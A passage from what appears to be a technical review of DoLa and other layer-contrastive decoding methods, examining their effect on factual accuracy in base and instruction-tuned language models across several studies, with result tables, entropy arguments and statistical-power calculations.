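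DoLa also failed on GPT-2 Medium, which does not fit this pattern neatly. With DoLa, the model scored below chance on both FACTOR sets, and Chuang and colleagues blamed its small size. Pythia has about 20 times as many parameters and still nearly collapsed on FACTOR without a threshold, which casts some doubt on that explanation.

The team suspected that a second stage of training might delay the point at which answers emerge. Many developers now finish with such a stage, which uses better text and a lower learning rate. The team tested this idea on OLMo, whose developers have released versions from different points in training. OLMo's lens readings hardly differed between the end of the first stage and the end of the second, and right and wrong answers were already rising together after 100 billion tokens, a third of Pythia's training total. That counts against the second stage as the cause,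 at least in OLMo. It also suggests that the joint rise appears too early in training to explain why DoLa works on lightly trained models and fails on the rest. Running DoLa itself on those versions of OLMo would be a more direct test, because the architecture would stay fixed while the amount of training grew.

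## Controlled tests on instruction-tuned models

All ten models in the re-run were base models, but most people use instruction-tuned ones. If layer contrast worked on those, its failure on recent base models would matter little in practice. Three studies, one from 2024 and two from 2026, have applied DoLa or a close variant to instruction-tuned models. None found a clear gain in factual accuracy, though gaps in each study limit what its results can rule out.

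### Chat versions of Llama 2

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that introduced context-aware decoding, compared greedy decoding, DoLa and twelve other methods in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*. They mainly tested Meta's Llama 2 7B and its instruction-tuned version, Llama 2 7B-Chat. They ran each method with its best settings for each data set. For DoLa, that meant choosing either the lower or upper half of the layers as the bucket.

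FActScore, run on biographies of 500 people, is their only test of factual accuracy in free text. They also ran AlpacaEval, which counts how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, across 805 requests. They ran both tests only on instruction-tuned models because base models follow instructions too poorly. Each cell below gives the score under greedy decoding, then with DoLa.

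| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | not run | 44.7 → 36.4 |
| AlpacaEval, wins | not run | 76.4 → 55.4 |
| XSUM, one-sentence news summaries | 27.2 → 25.9 | 16.4 → 8.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail, three-sentence news summaries | 23.4 → 22.6 | 22.6 → 16.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.9 → 62.0 | 50.6 → 52.7 |
| StrategyQA | 60.8 → 61.9 | 59.9 → 59.6 |
| HumanEval, programming | 12.8 → 15.2 | 12.8 → 15.9 |
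| Wikitext, continuing a passage | 23.5 → 85.4 | 77.7 → 38.8 |

DoLa did far worse on the chat model than any other method. On FActScore it lost 8 points, while the thirteen other methods, including greedy decoding, scored between 44.1 and 47.8. On AlpacaEval it lost 21 points, while the others scored between 75.5 and 81.2. Contrastive decoding with a weaker model scored slightly above greedy decoding on both benchmarks.

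Much of the damage may come from a failure to stop. Shi and colleagues found that the chat model did not end its answers properly under DoLa. The losses fit this explanation. One-sentence summaries lost almost half their score, as one would expect if the text ran on after the summary. Scores held up on CommonsenseQA and HumanEval, where a grader presumably needs only the chosen option or the code. DoLa's continuations of news articles were also very repetitive, scoring 47 on a diversity scale where every other method scored between 86 and 93.

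Text that runs on can lower FActScore even if the model recalls facts as well as before. In a hypothetical example, a biography contains 30 statements and Wikipedia supports 14 of them, for a score of 47 per cent. If the model then adds 10 more statements, of which Wikipedia supports one, the score falls to 37.5 per cent (15/40), although the biography itself has not changed. Shi and colleagues give no scores with the surplus text removed. Their result shows that DoLa made this chat model worse to use, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of the part of the answer a reader would want.

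They do not explain why the model kept writing under DoLa, but the formula suggests a possible reason. An instruction-tuned model ends an answer by producing a special token. Suppose the final layer gives that token a probability of 0.60 and gives 0.10 to a word that opens another sentence, while the premature layer gives them 0.30 and 0.01. The ratios of final to premature probability are 2 and 10, so DoLa favors the word and the answer continues. This would happen whenever an early layer already predicts that the answer is complete, which is plausible because ending an answer is a decision about form.

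Shi and colleagues also ran DoLa on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B and 70B, but only on three tasks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MBPP (short programming problems) and Wikinews (continuing a news article).

| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Wikinews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.9 → 15.4 | 17.8 → 18.4 | 40.1 → 94.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.8 → 28.6 | 23.0 → 23.8 | 62.0 → 91.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4 → 61.3 | 41.8 → 37.0 | 42.4 → 94.3 |
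| Llama 2 7B-Chat | 24.8 → 22.1 | 17.2 → 18.0 | 58.3 → 64.0 |
| Llama 2 13B-Chat | 34.6 → 33.1 | 22.6 → 23.6 | 77.4 → 70.7 |
| Llama 2 70B-Chat | 51.9 → 48.8 | 31.4 → 30.2 | 77.5 → 69.6 |

Wikinews scores measure how closely the continuations, taken together, resemble human writing. The base models repeated themselves badly under greedy decoding. DoLa largely fixed this at all three sizes, and contrastive methods were originally meant to solve this problem. The chat models repeated themselves much less even without DoLa, and DoLa made their continuations worse at 13B and 70B.

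On GSM8K, DoLa lowered the scores of all three chat models by 1.4 to 3.1 points, while the base models' scores changed by −0.2 to +3.9 points. It also lowered the scores of two versions of 13B-Chat with weights stored at lower precision, by 2.5 and 4.0 points. With 1,319 problems, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so most of these changes would mean little alone. But all five chat scores fell, which is unlikely to be chance. Instruction training seems to change DoLa's effect, though the difference could also come from the prompts, which included eight worked examples before each problem for the base models and none for the chat models.

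The appendix also covers base and tuned versions of CodeLlama, Qwen, MPT, Mistral, DeepSeek-MoE and Llama 3. It includes no DoLa results for these models because Shi and colleagues found it difficult to decide which layers to contrast in each one. The study's evidence against DoLa on tuned models therefore comes only from Llama 2.

### Confidence and the room for change

Shi and colleagues found that the choice between most decoding methods mattered less on chat models than on base models. They measured the spread by dividing the standard deviation of the fourteen scores by their average. On GSM8K, the spread was 23 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 6 per cent for 7B-Chat. At 70B, it was 12 per cent for the base model and 2 per cent for the chat model. They suggest that chat models repeat themselves less, write in a more regular structure, and are more confident about the next token.

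They measured confidence by entropy, which is

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The average entropy on GSM8K was 1.05 for the base model and 0.27 for the chat model. On MBPP the figures were 1.21 and 0.39, and on Wikinews 2.37 and 0.52. If the logarithms are natural ones, an entropy of 1.05 is what a model would have if it were choosing among about 2.9 equally probable tokens, and 0.27 corresponds to about 1.3.

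The plausibility threshold makes the consequence for DoLa exact. If the top token has probability p, no other token can have more than 1 − p. A rival is a candidate only if its probability is at least αp, so the top token has no rivals at all once

1 − p < αp, that is, p > 1 / (1 + α)

With α at 0.1, DoLa must choose the same token as greedy decoding whenever the final layer gives a token a probability above 0.91, whatever the premature layer contains. A 92 to 8 split between two tokens exceeds this limit, and its entropy of 0.28 is close to the chat model's average on GSM8K. That average will include many tokens that are nearly certain and a few that leave a real choice.

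A tuned model's confidence can explain why a decoding method has little effect on it, but not why DoLa did so much harm. A method that changed no tokens would score the same as greedy decoding. But changing even one token can lower the score substantially if that token should have ended the answer.

The figures also come from mathematics, code and news, where much of the text follows predictably from what precedes it. The first word of the answer to an obscure question is harder to predict. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy at that position over 22,267 factual questions, using public checkpoints from successive training stages. For Llama 3.1 8B and the Tülu 3 models built on it, entropy fell from 3.63 in the base model to 2.82 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.15 after preference training, and 1.94 after a final stage that rewarded answers a program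 could verify. Each stage made the model more confident, which supports the account from 2024. But an entropy of 1.94 still corresponds to about seven equally probable tokens, so on average the tuned model left DoLa considerable room to change the choice of fact. In a second series, built on Mistral 7B, entropy fell much further, from 3.15 to 0.70, so the amount of room depends on the training recipe.

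### Sun's six controls

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later model than Llama 2 7B-Chat (2023), on free-form TruthfulQA. With greedy decoding alone, it had a truthful-and-informative score of 61 per cent on all 817 questions, compared with 27 per cent for LLaMA-7B in the original DoLa experiments. The two studies used different judges, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the higher baseline leaves contrastive decoding less room for improvement.

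Sun tested seven versions of DoLa. Three chose the premature layer dynamically from the early, middle or late layers, one chose it from every fourth layer, and three always used layer 8, 16 or 24. All seven scored between 58 and 60 per cent, below greedy decoding's score of about 61. In the main comparison, on 100 questions, the best version scored 58 per cent and greedy decoding scored 59. DoLa gave truthful answers one percentage point less often than greedy decoding, and informative answers two points less often.

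These two sets of figures can't come from the same questions, because the best of the seven versions scores 60 in one and 58 in the other. Other experiments in the paper used 200 questions, on which greedy decoding scored exactly 61.0, so the comparison of all seven versions may have used those questions too.

The six controls are meant to separate real gains from measurement errors. Sun demonstrates them mostly on TRACE-LD, a small trained add-on that adjusts a model's logits, not on DoLa.

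Contamination, the first of the six, is training on test questions. TRACE-LD appeared to gain 7.5 points when its training data overlapped with 27 per cent of TruthfulQA, and 1.0 point when the data came from another benchmark, HaluEval. But a second experiment with the same 27 per cent overlap produced a loss of 1.5 points, so the effect of contamination is less clear than the first comparison suggests. DoLa has no training phase, but a milder form of the problem can arise if an experimenter uses the test questions to pick the best layers. Sun's best-of-seven score had that advantage and was still lower than the score for greedy decoding.

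The choice of judge mattered much more. With Llama-3.3-70B as judge and the default prompt, TRACE-LD scored 1 point higher than greedy decoding. With a more detailed marking prompt, it scored 3 points lower than greedy decoding under the same judge and 21 points lower under Qwen-235B. The greedy score was 59, 83 or 70 per cent, depending on the judge and the prompt. The paper reports that the prompt's wording changes scores by 7 points, but its own results for greedy decoding show a change of 24. DoLa was scored under only one judge configuration, and its baseline of 59 matches the greedy score under the default prompt.

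The third control compared DoLa with simpler alternatives. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3, which lets the model occasionally choose a token other than the most probable one, raised the score by 2 points on the 100 questions. Restricting the choice to the most probable tokens that together hold half the probability raised it by the same amount. No version of DoLa raised the score as much as these methods, which each change one setting and don't need access to the model's layers.

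In separate controls for answer length and refusals, TRACE-LD's gain of 1.0 shrank to 0.5 among answers of similar length and became a loss of 2.2 among questions the model did not refuse. Sun does not give this breakdown for DoLa, where it would be especially useful because much of DoLa's original gain on the larger LLaMA models came from fewer refusals.

The last two controls measure noise. Repeating the evaluation with three random seeds moved scores by about 1.3 points. Sun also computed confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new sets of questions from the original set thousands of times and recording how much the result varies. On all 817 questions, TRACE-LD's gain of 1.0 turned into a loss of 2.0, with an interval from −4.9 to +1.1. Having the model criticise and rewrite its own answer gained 12 points on the first 100 questions but only 3.1 on the full set. A result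 from 100 questions can evidently be far off, and the full-set table has no row for DoLa.

### What a hundred questions can rule out

Sun states that the experiment could detect an effect of 4.8 points with 80 per cent power, meaning that a true effect of that size would give a statistically significant result four times out of five. The results section ties this figure to 817 questions, while the discussion of limitations ties it to 200. The published counts show which is more likely. When two methods answer the same questions, only the questions where the verdicts differ affect the comparison, and the standard error is roughly

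√(wins + losses) / number of questions

For TRACE-LD, with 72 wins and 88 losses, the standard error is √160/817, or 1.55 points. The smallest effect detectable with 80 per cent power is about 2.8 standard errors, or 4.3 points here. With 200 questions and the same rate of differing verdicts, it would be nearly 9 points. The figure of 4.8 therefore applies to the full benchmark.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so the detectable effect on 100 questions is

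4.8 × √(817/100) ≈ 13.7 points

With 100 questions, Sun had a reasonable chance of detecting gains as large as the 12 to 17 points first reported on LLaMA, but little chance of detecting much smaller ones.

A detectable effect of 13.7 points implies a standard error of about 4.9, so the 95 per cent interval around DoLa's loss of 1 point runs from about −11 to +9. This assumes that DoLa changes as many verdicts as the methods for which Sun gives counts. The interval excludes every free-form gain that Chuang and colleagues reported for the LLaMA models and their 19-point gain on MPT-7B. It does not exclude a gain of 5 points, which would be worth having for a method that needs no training. If all seven versions ran on 200 questions, the upper limit for the best of them would be about +6. The seven disappointing scores are not independent confirmations, because the versions shared the same questions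 and baseline.

Sun's version of DoLa may also differ from the original. Sun rewrote the method because the original code requires an old version of a software library that does not support Llama 3's attention design. Running the new code on LLaMA-7B would have shown whether it reproduced the old gain, but the paper includes no such run, and Sun lists the fidelity of the code as a threat to the paper's conclusions. An error in the code could have hidden a gain, but the result agrees with that of Da Silva and colleagues, who found that DoLa changed nothing on the base version of Llama 3 8B.

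### Layer contrast on confident errors

Neither study shows which answers layer contrast changes. Huang and colleagues examined this directly, as part of a larger argument that instruction training makes models confidently wrong. They call an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. Their questions come from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. In their main results, the base version of Mistral 7B gave 97 confident wrong answers and the instruction-tuned version gave 1,366. Across five such pairs, the tuned model gave 10 to 35 times as many as the base model.

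The paper's accuracy figures are inconsistent. In the main results, Mistral 7B's accuracy falls from 52 to 42 per cent with instruction training, but in an appendix breakdown it rises on both sets of questions. Confident errors increase in both places, so that finding is safer to rely on than the accuracy figures.

For the layer-contrast test, the team took 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers from each of two models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B. They used a simplified form of DoLa. Instead of choosing a premature layer for each token, they always subtracted the same one, with a contrast weight β:

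score(x) = final logit of x − β × earlier logit of x

When β is 1, this formula ranks tokens the same way DoLa's score does for a given layer, provided the earlier logits are the ones used to compute that layer's probabilities. The formula has no plausibility threshold.

The team measured recovery, the share of the 200 errors that became correct; retention, the share of the 200 correct answers that stayed correct; and net gain, the number of errors corrected minus the number of correct answers lost. They ruled out any setting with retention below 97 per cent because they held that a correction method should not destroy the model's existing knowledge. They tried 24 configurations and reported eight.

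| Model | Layer subtracted | Logits | β | Recovery (%) | Retention (%) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 32 | raw | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.0 | −2 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 32 | normalised | 0.5 | 1.5 | 97.0 | −3 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 of 32 | normalised | 0.5 | 3.5 | 88.5 | −16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | normalised | 0.5 | 11.0 | 92.0 | +6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 of 36 | normalised | 0.2 | 2.0 | 100.0 | +4 |
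| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | normalised | 0.5 | 4.0 | 55.5 | −81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 of 36 | raw | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −196 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | raw | 0.2 | 2.0 | 100.0 | +4 |

The best net gain among the permitted settings was 2 to 4 answers out of 400. Subtracting layer 20 of Mistral 7B corrected 22 errors, far more than anything else in the table, but it made 16 correct answers wrong.

In the worst case, Qwen3-8B kept only 2 of its 200 correct answers. The scale of the logits is a likelier cause than the growing contrast weight that Huang and colleagues describe. The collapse happened at a weight of 0.2, the lowest in the table, and the model kept all 200 answers with the same layer and weight when the logits were normalised. The appendix's formula sends the earlier layer's output straight to the output matrix, without the normalisation step applied to the final layer's output. If the earlier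 logits were more than five times as large as the final ones and ranked tokens in much the same order, subtracting a fifth of them would reverse the ranking. The right answer's typical rank fell from 7th to 4,533rd, which fits this explanation. A plausibility threshold would have prevented most of this, because nearly all the tokens in confident answers are too probable for any rival to pass it, so the collapse is weak evidence about DoLa as people normally use it.

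A second experiment is a fairer test because it includes a control. The team applied layer contrast to four models that they class as instruction-tuned, subtracting the layer two below the last at a weight of 0.2. As the control, they re-ran the same questions with greedy decoding. An error counts as removed if the model gives the right answer, hedges or declines to answer. Each cell shows the result for the greedy re-run, then for layer contrast.

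| Model | Confident errors removed (%) | Correct answers kept (%) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.7 → 6.2 | 99.8 → 99.5 | +21 → +34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5 → 5.7 | 100.0 → 80.5 | +3 → −83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 → 3.4 | 99.7 → 99.0 | +17 → +14 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference training | 0.5 → 2.2 | 98.8 → 98.3 | −3 → +2 |

Re-running greedy decoding alone removed up to 3.7 per cent of the errors, presumably because of small differences in prompts or answer extraction. Compared with that re-run, layer contrast removed a further 2.5 per cent on Mistral, 1.7 per cent on Tülu and almost none on Llama 3.1. It removed more on Qwen3-8B but also lost a fifth of the correct answers. The paper's headline figure for DoLa, an 8.3 per cent reduction on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, amounts to 27 errors out of 324 and has no greedy re-run for comparison.

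### Why the confident errors persisted

Huang and colleagues argue that instruction training, and preference training in particular, widens the gap between the top logit and the rest in the last few layers, and that subtracting an earlier layer cannot close it. Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by M in the final layer. On obscure questions, they assume, a middle layer rates all the candidate answers about equally, so that any two of its logits differ by at most 2ε, where ε is small. After the subtraction, the wrong answer still leads by at least

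M − 2βε

They put M at 3.8 or more in tuned models and 2βε at 0.3 to 0.6, which leaves the wrong answer comfortably ahead.

The algebra is correct, but it covers only questions for which the middle layer has no information about the right answer. The team's measurements show that in many confident errors, the model does have some information about the right answer. On TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer was among the model's five most probable tokens in 46 per cent of Mistral's confident errors and 56 per cent of Qwen's. On PopQA, where many questions concern obscure subjects, the figures were 21 and 28 per cent. The team also trained a simple classifier on middle-layer activations of Mistral 7B, and it separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 from layer 16 upwards (0.5 would be guessing and 1 perfect). Those layers therefore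 contain some sign of error, but layer contrast can use it only if it takes the form of a higher score for the right answer, which it need not.

The plausibility threshold provides a simpler reason. With α at 0.1, a token is a candidate only if its logit is within log 10, or 2.3, of the top one. In the confident errors, the right answer trailed by about 10 logits on average. Even where it ranked second to fifth, the typical gap was 4.5 to 5.3, which makes the wrong token about 90 times as probable or more. DoLa with its usual threshold would have excluded the right answer before comparing any layers. Without the threshold, DoLa could promote many useless tokens, since between a quarter and two fifths of the tokens ranked second to fifth were word fragments or punctuation.

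DoLa is therefore least likely to help with confident errors, which are a minority of the wrong answers in the main results: 11 per cent for tuned Mistral 7B, 13 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues did not try layer contrast on the remaining errors, where the model was less sure and a different choice at one token could more easily have produced the right answer. Their experiment shows that layer contrast does not correct confident errors, which are serious because the user has no warning, but it does not measure the effect on overall accuracy.

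The explanation also applies to base models. When the team compared only confident answers, the gap between the top two logits grew in the same late layers in base and tuned models, whether the answers were right or wrong. Da Silva and colleagues saw a similar joint rise in base models. Instruction training produces many more confident errors, but a confident error in a base model would be just as hard for DoLa to correct.

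### Training stage or base model

Sun suggests that instruction training already achieves most of what adjusting a model's output can. On this view, DoLa and instruction training correct the same errors, leaving DoLa little to correct in instruction-tuned models. The alternative is that DoLa doesn't improve factuality in newer base models even before instruction training.

The existing results suggest that instruction training is not needed to explain DoLa's lack of benefit, at least for the models in question. Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa made almost no difference to the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and most of the tuned models in the three studies come from these families. Llama-3-8B-Instruct would probably have gained nothing even if instruction training had no effect on DoLa. But Sun tested free-form answers and Da Silva and colleagues did not, and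 a base model could conceivably gain on those while its multiple-choice and FACTOR scores stayed the same.

On GSM8K, DoLa hurt every chat version of Llama 2 but did little or no harm to the base versions, which shows that instruction training can also matter by itself. Confidence rises from one training stage to the next, which is a reason to expect this effect. Both explanations could therefore be true, but of different models.

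Testing whether instruction training or the newer base models explain the failures requires a model that DoLa helps before instruction training. Suitable pairs would be LLaMA-7B and Alpaca, a version of it that researchers at Stanford University trained to follow instructions, or MPT-7B and MPT-7B-Instruct. Both models in a pair would need the same questions, judge and prompt. If the gain disappeared in the tuned version, instruction training would be the cause. If it survived, the explanation for the failures on newer models would have to lie in the base models. A newer pair, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would show whether DoLa improves the newer base model's free-form answers at all. If it didn't, instruction training could not have removed the gain.

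None of the three studies made either comparison. Shi and colleagues ran DoLa on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 but scored factual text only for the chat model. In their appendix, they also ran both versions of MPT with twelve decoding methods but did not include DoLa. Sun lists the base version of Llama 3 8B among the models but reports no DoLa result for it. Huang and colleagues tested five pairs of base and tuned models on all 22,267 questions but report layer-contrast results only for tuned models.

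## DoLa and SLED in later papers, on other benchmarks

Since 2024, several papers introducing new decoding methods have used DoLa as a baseline. Together they cover instruction-tuned models from six developers and test the recall of ordinary facts more widely than the studies above. On recall and on long answers, DoLa mostly scored about the same as greedy decoding. On free-form TruthfulQA, its effect ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 16, and teams running the same model sometimes got very different results.

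### DoLa as a baseline

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, tested six chat models. Besides TruthfulQA they used two tests of longer answers. For the biographies test, the model lists five achievements of a computer scientist, and GPT-4 checks each one against Wikipedia. LongFact asks for a detailed description of an object, which often runs to more than a thousand tokens. One language model splits the description into separate claims and another judges each claim. The score combines precision P, the share of claims that are true, with recall R, the number of true claims divided by 128:

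F1@128 = 2PR / (P + R)

A short, accurate answer has low recall, so LongFact penalises the omissions that FActScore ignores.

*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on five models, using TruthfulQA and LongFact. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four models, using TruthfulQA and two tests of short-answer recall, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Natural Questions is a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The table gives DoLa's score minus greedy decoding's, in percentage points. TruthfulQA here means the free-form version, and the recall tests count exact matches.

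| Paper | Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama 2 7B-Chat | −1.6 | – | – | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| | Llama 3 8B Instruct | +1.2 | – | – | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | −0.5 | – | – | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| | Qwen 2 7B Instruct | −0.5 | – | – | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| | Gemma 2 9B, tuned | +0.1 | – | – | −1.3 | +0.6 |
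| | GLM-4 9B Chat | +0.4 | – | – | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | +12.8 | – | – | – | −4.0 |
| | GLM-4 9B Chat | −7.6 | – | – | – | +0.7 |
| | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | +13.9 | – | – | – | −1.3 |
| | Gemma 2 9B, tuned | +13.7 | – | – | – | +1.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V2-Lite Chat | +2.3 | – | – | – | +0.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +15.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | – | – |
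| | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | +15.5 | 0.0 | +0.2 | – | – |
| | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | +13.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | – | – |
| | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | +11.4 | −0.2 | +0.3 | – | – |

Researchers who propose a rival method gain nothing if DoLa does well, and they may spend little time tuning it. Cheng and colleagues used the upper layers for every benchmark, whereas Chuang and colleagues had picked a bucket for each task on validation data. Yu and colleagues tried two buckets and reported the better one for each benchmark. None of the three papers gives confidence intervals for DoLa's gains or losses. A small loss is therefore weak evidence that DoLa does harm, but a large gain deserves more attention because the researchers had no reason to want one.

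In Cheng and colleagues' results, DoLa had very little effect, lowering all three scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points when averaged over the six models. On TruthfulQA and biographies, it helped three models and hurt three. The half-point gain on Llama 3 biographies would be only about five more correct statements, even if the test set included all 250 scientists.

Integrative decoding, which Cheng and colleagues proposed, raised TruthfulQA scores by 4 to 11 points and biography accuracy by 1 to 15 with the same models and questions. These gains show that improvement was possible on these benchmarks and that the models still had errors to correct. The method first samples several answers. It then asks the question again with a different sampled answer in each prompt, and picks the next token by adding up the log-probabilities from all the prompts. With four samples, its latency is about eleven times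 that of greedy decoding.

Llama 2 7B-Chat lost 8 points on FActScore when Shi and colleagues ran DoLa, but here it lost only 0.6 points on biographies and 0.1 on LongFact, where precision fell from 88.1 to 88.0 per cent. LongFact precision would probably have fallen further if the model had again failed to end its answers. The 2024 failure therefore seems to come from that team's code or settings, and DoLa does not always prevent this model from ending its answers.

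### Refusals and the TruthfulQA gains

The large gains on TruthfulQA are harder to interpret. All three papers multiply the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, rather than measuring the share that are both. If a model refuses half the questions and answers the other half falsely, the refusals count as truthful and the false answers as informative. Each share is 50 per cent, so the product is 25 per cent, although no answer is both truthful and informative.

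Yu and colleagues give the two shares separately. Each cell shows the percentage under greedy decoding, then with DoLa.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.9 → 79.1 | 42.0 → 66.5 | 37.3 → 52.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 84.8 → 72.0 | 44.7 → 74.2 | 37.9 → 53.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 73.4 → 57.3 | 51.3 → 89.2 | 37.6 → 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 78.2 → 78.1 | 76.5 → 91.1 | 59.8 → 71.2 |

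DoLa made false answers more common on all three Llama models. For the 8B model, their share rose from 11 to 21 per cent, and the product improved only because the model answered many more questions. With DoLa, Mistral gave informative answers to 15 per cent more of the questions without giving more false ones, which is an improvement for anyone who wants an answer.

Zhang and colleagues report stronger evidence in DoLa's favour. On Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, DoLa raised the share of truthful answers by 5 to 8 points and the share of informative answers by 13 to 21. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each answer correct or wrong against a list of reference answers, and the Gemma 2 figures suggest that it marked many uninformative answers wrong. Under greedy decoding, 54 per cent of Gemma 2's answers were truthful and 48 per cent uninformative. If every uninformative answer had counted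 as truthful, only 6 per cent would have been both truthful and informative, which is hard to believe of a model that scored 67 per cent in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. Some of the gain in truthfulness may therefore come from fewer uninformative answers.

The share of answers that were informative under greedy decoding accounts for most of the disagreement between papers. In eight of the fifteen comparisons this share was below 80 per cent, and DoLa raised the product in all eight, by 2 to 16 points. In the other seven it was above 85 per cent, and the change in the product ranged from −7.6 to +1.2 points. Gemma 2 appears in both groups. Its greedy answers were informative 98 per cent of the time in Cheng and colleagues' tests and 52 per cent of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests, presumably because the prompts or judges differed. DoLa added 0.1 points in the first case and 13.7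 in the second.

Zhang and colleagues also built a method that switches layer contrast on for some tokens and off for others. It raised the share of truthful answers on all five models, by 5 to 13 points. This somewhat supports the view that contrast helps when applied to the right tokens. But the switch was trained on hallucinations marked by GPT-4o, including some in answers to TruthfulQA questions. The gains therefore cannot be credited to layer contrast alone, and they would be inflated if the training and test questions overlapped.

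### A premature layer with almost no information

On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, there is good reason to doubt that subtracting a layer caused the fall in refusals. Yu and colleagues measured the entropy of the premature layer's predictions over 1,000 TriviaQA prompts. It averaged 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the highest possible entropy, with every token equally probable, is

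log 128,256 ≈ 11.76

The premature layer's token distribution was therefore almost uniform. On average, fewer than one of its 25 most probable tokens was also in the full model's top 25.

Dividing by the probabilities from a perfectly uniform layer would not change the ranking of tokens. A gap of 0.012 from the maximum corresponds to probabilities that typically vary by around 15 per cent between tokens. Dividing by such similar probabilities can reverse the order of two tokens only if they were nearly tied. This agrees with what Da Silva and colleagues saw with the logit lens.

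DoLa's selection rule makes the problem worse. A layer that has not formed a prediction differs greatly from the final layer, so the rule tends to select it. DoLa is meant to choose layers dynamically, but when Yu and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, it consistently chose layer 16 from layers 16 to 31 and layer 0 from layers 0 to 15. This cannot be the whole reason for DoLa's failures, however. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) found that DoLa also chose layer 16 more than 80 per cent of the time on LLaMA-7B, the model on which it works best.

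The repetition penalty is a more likely cause of the drop in refusals, and it may also have affected the original Llama 1 results. Yu and colleagues set it to 1.2 for their own method, following DoLa, but do not make clear whether they also used it for greedy decoding. In the Hugging Face software that they used for DoLa, the penalty applies by default to tokens that appear in the prompt, and their prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The penalty divides positive logits by 1.2, so a word from that phrase with a logit of 20 would drop to 16.7, a far larger change than the contrast could make with a nearly uniform layer. Two other methods in the comparison, which adjust probabilities quite differently, raised Mistral's informative share to 88 and 91 per cent, close to DoLa's 91. A shared penalty setting would explain this similarity. Running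 greedy decoding with the same penalty would show whether it caused the drop in refusals.

### Short-answer recall

The best evidence on plain factual recall also comes from Yu and colleagues, because their test sets were large (11,313 questions for TriviaQA and 3,610 for Natural Questions). DoLa changed the exact-match score by at most 0.4 points on each of the four models, even with the better bucket for each benchmark. Its gain on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B was 33 questions. The standard error of a single score on that test is about 0.4 points, so a 2-point gain would have been easy to detect.

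A second measure, F1, scores the word overlap between the output and the reference answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, F1 fell by 0.9 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, although exact match rose slightly. F1 is lower than exact match in most of these results, which should not happen if exact match is strict, so the exact-match score probably counts any output that contains the right answer as correct. If so, DoLa made the answers slightly wordier and did not help the model recall more facts.

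The same team's method, PruneCD, tries to replace DoLa's uninformative premature layer with something more informative. It creates a weaker version of the model by skipping a few middle layers and running the rest. On average, 15 or 16 of the weaker version's 25 most probable tokens are also in the full model's top 25. Even with this better contrast, exact match rose by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on the two recall tests, so the flatness of DoLa's premature layer is only part of the problem. Contrasting a model with a weaker version of itself seems to help little on recall questions.

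*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) tested three base models. Its "raw" baseline differs from DoLa in more than the lack of contrast, which may explain why the gains appear larger. The paper lists a sampling temperature of 0.9, so this baseline apparently used random sampling, not greedy decoding. It also had no repetition penalty, whereas DoLa had one of 1.2. A second baseline allows a fairer comparison because it has the same repetition penalty and plausibility threshold as DoLa, but no contrast. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

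| Model | Test | Raw | Threshold, no contrast | DoLa, lower layers | DoLa, upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 39.1 | 44.1 | 41.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 11.5 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 10.2 |
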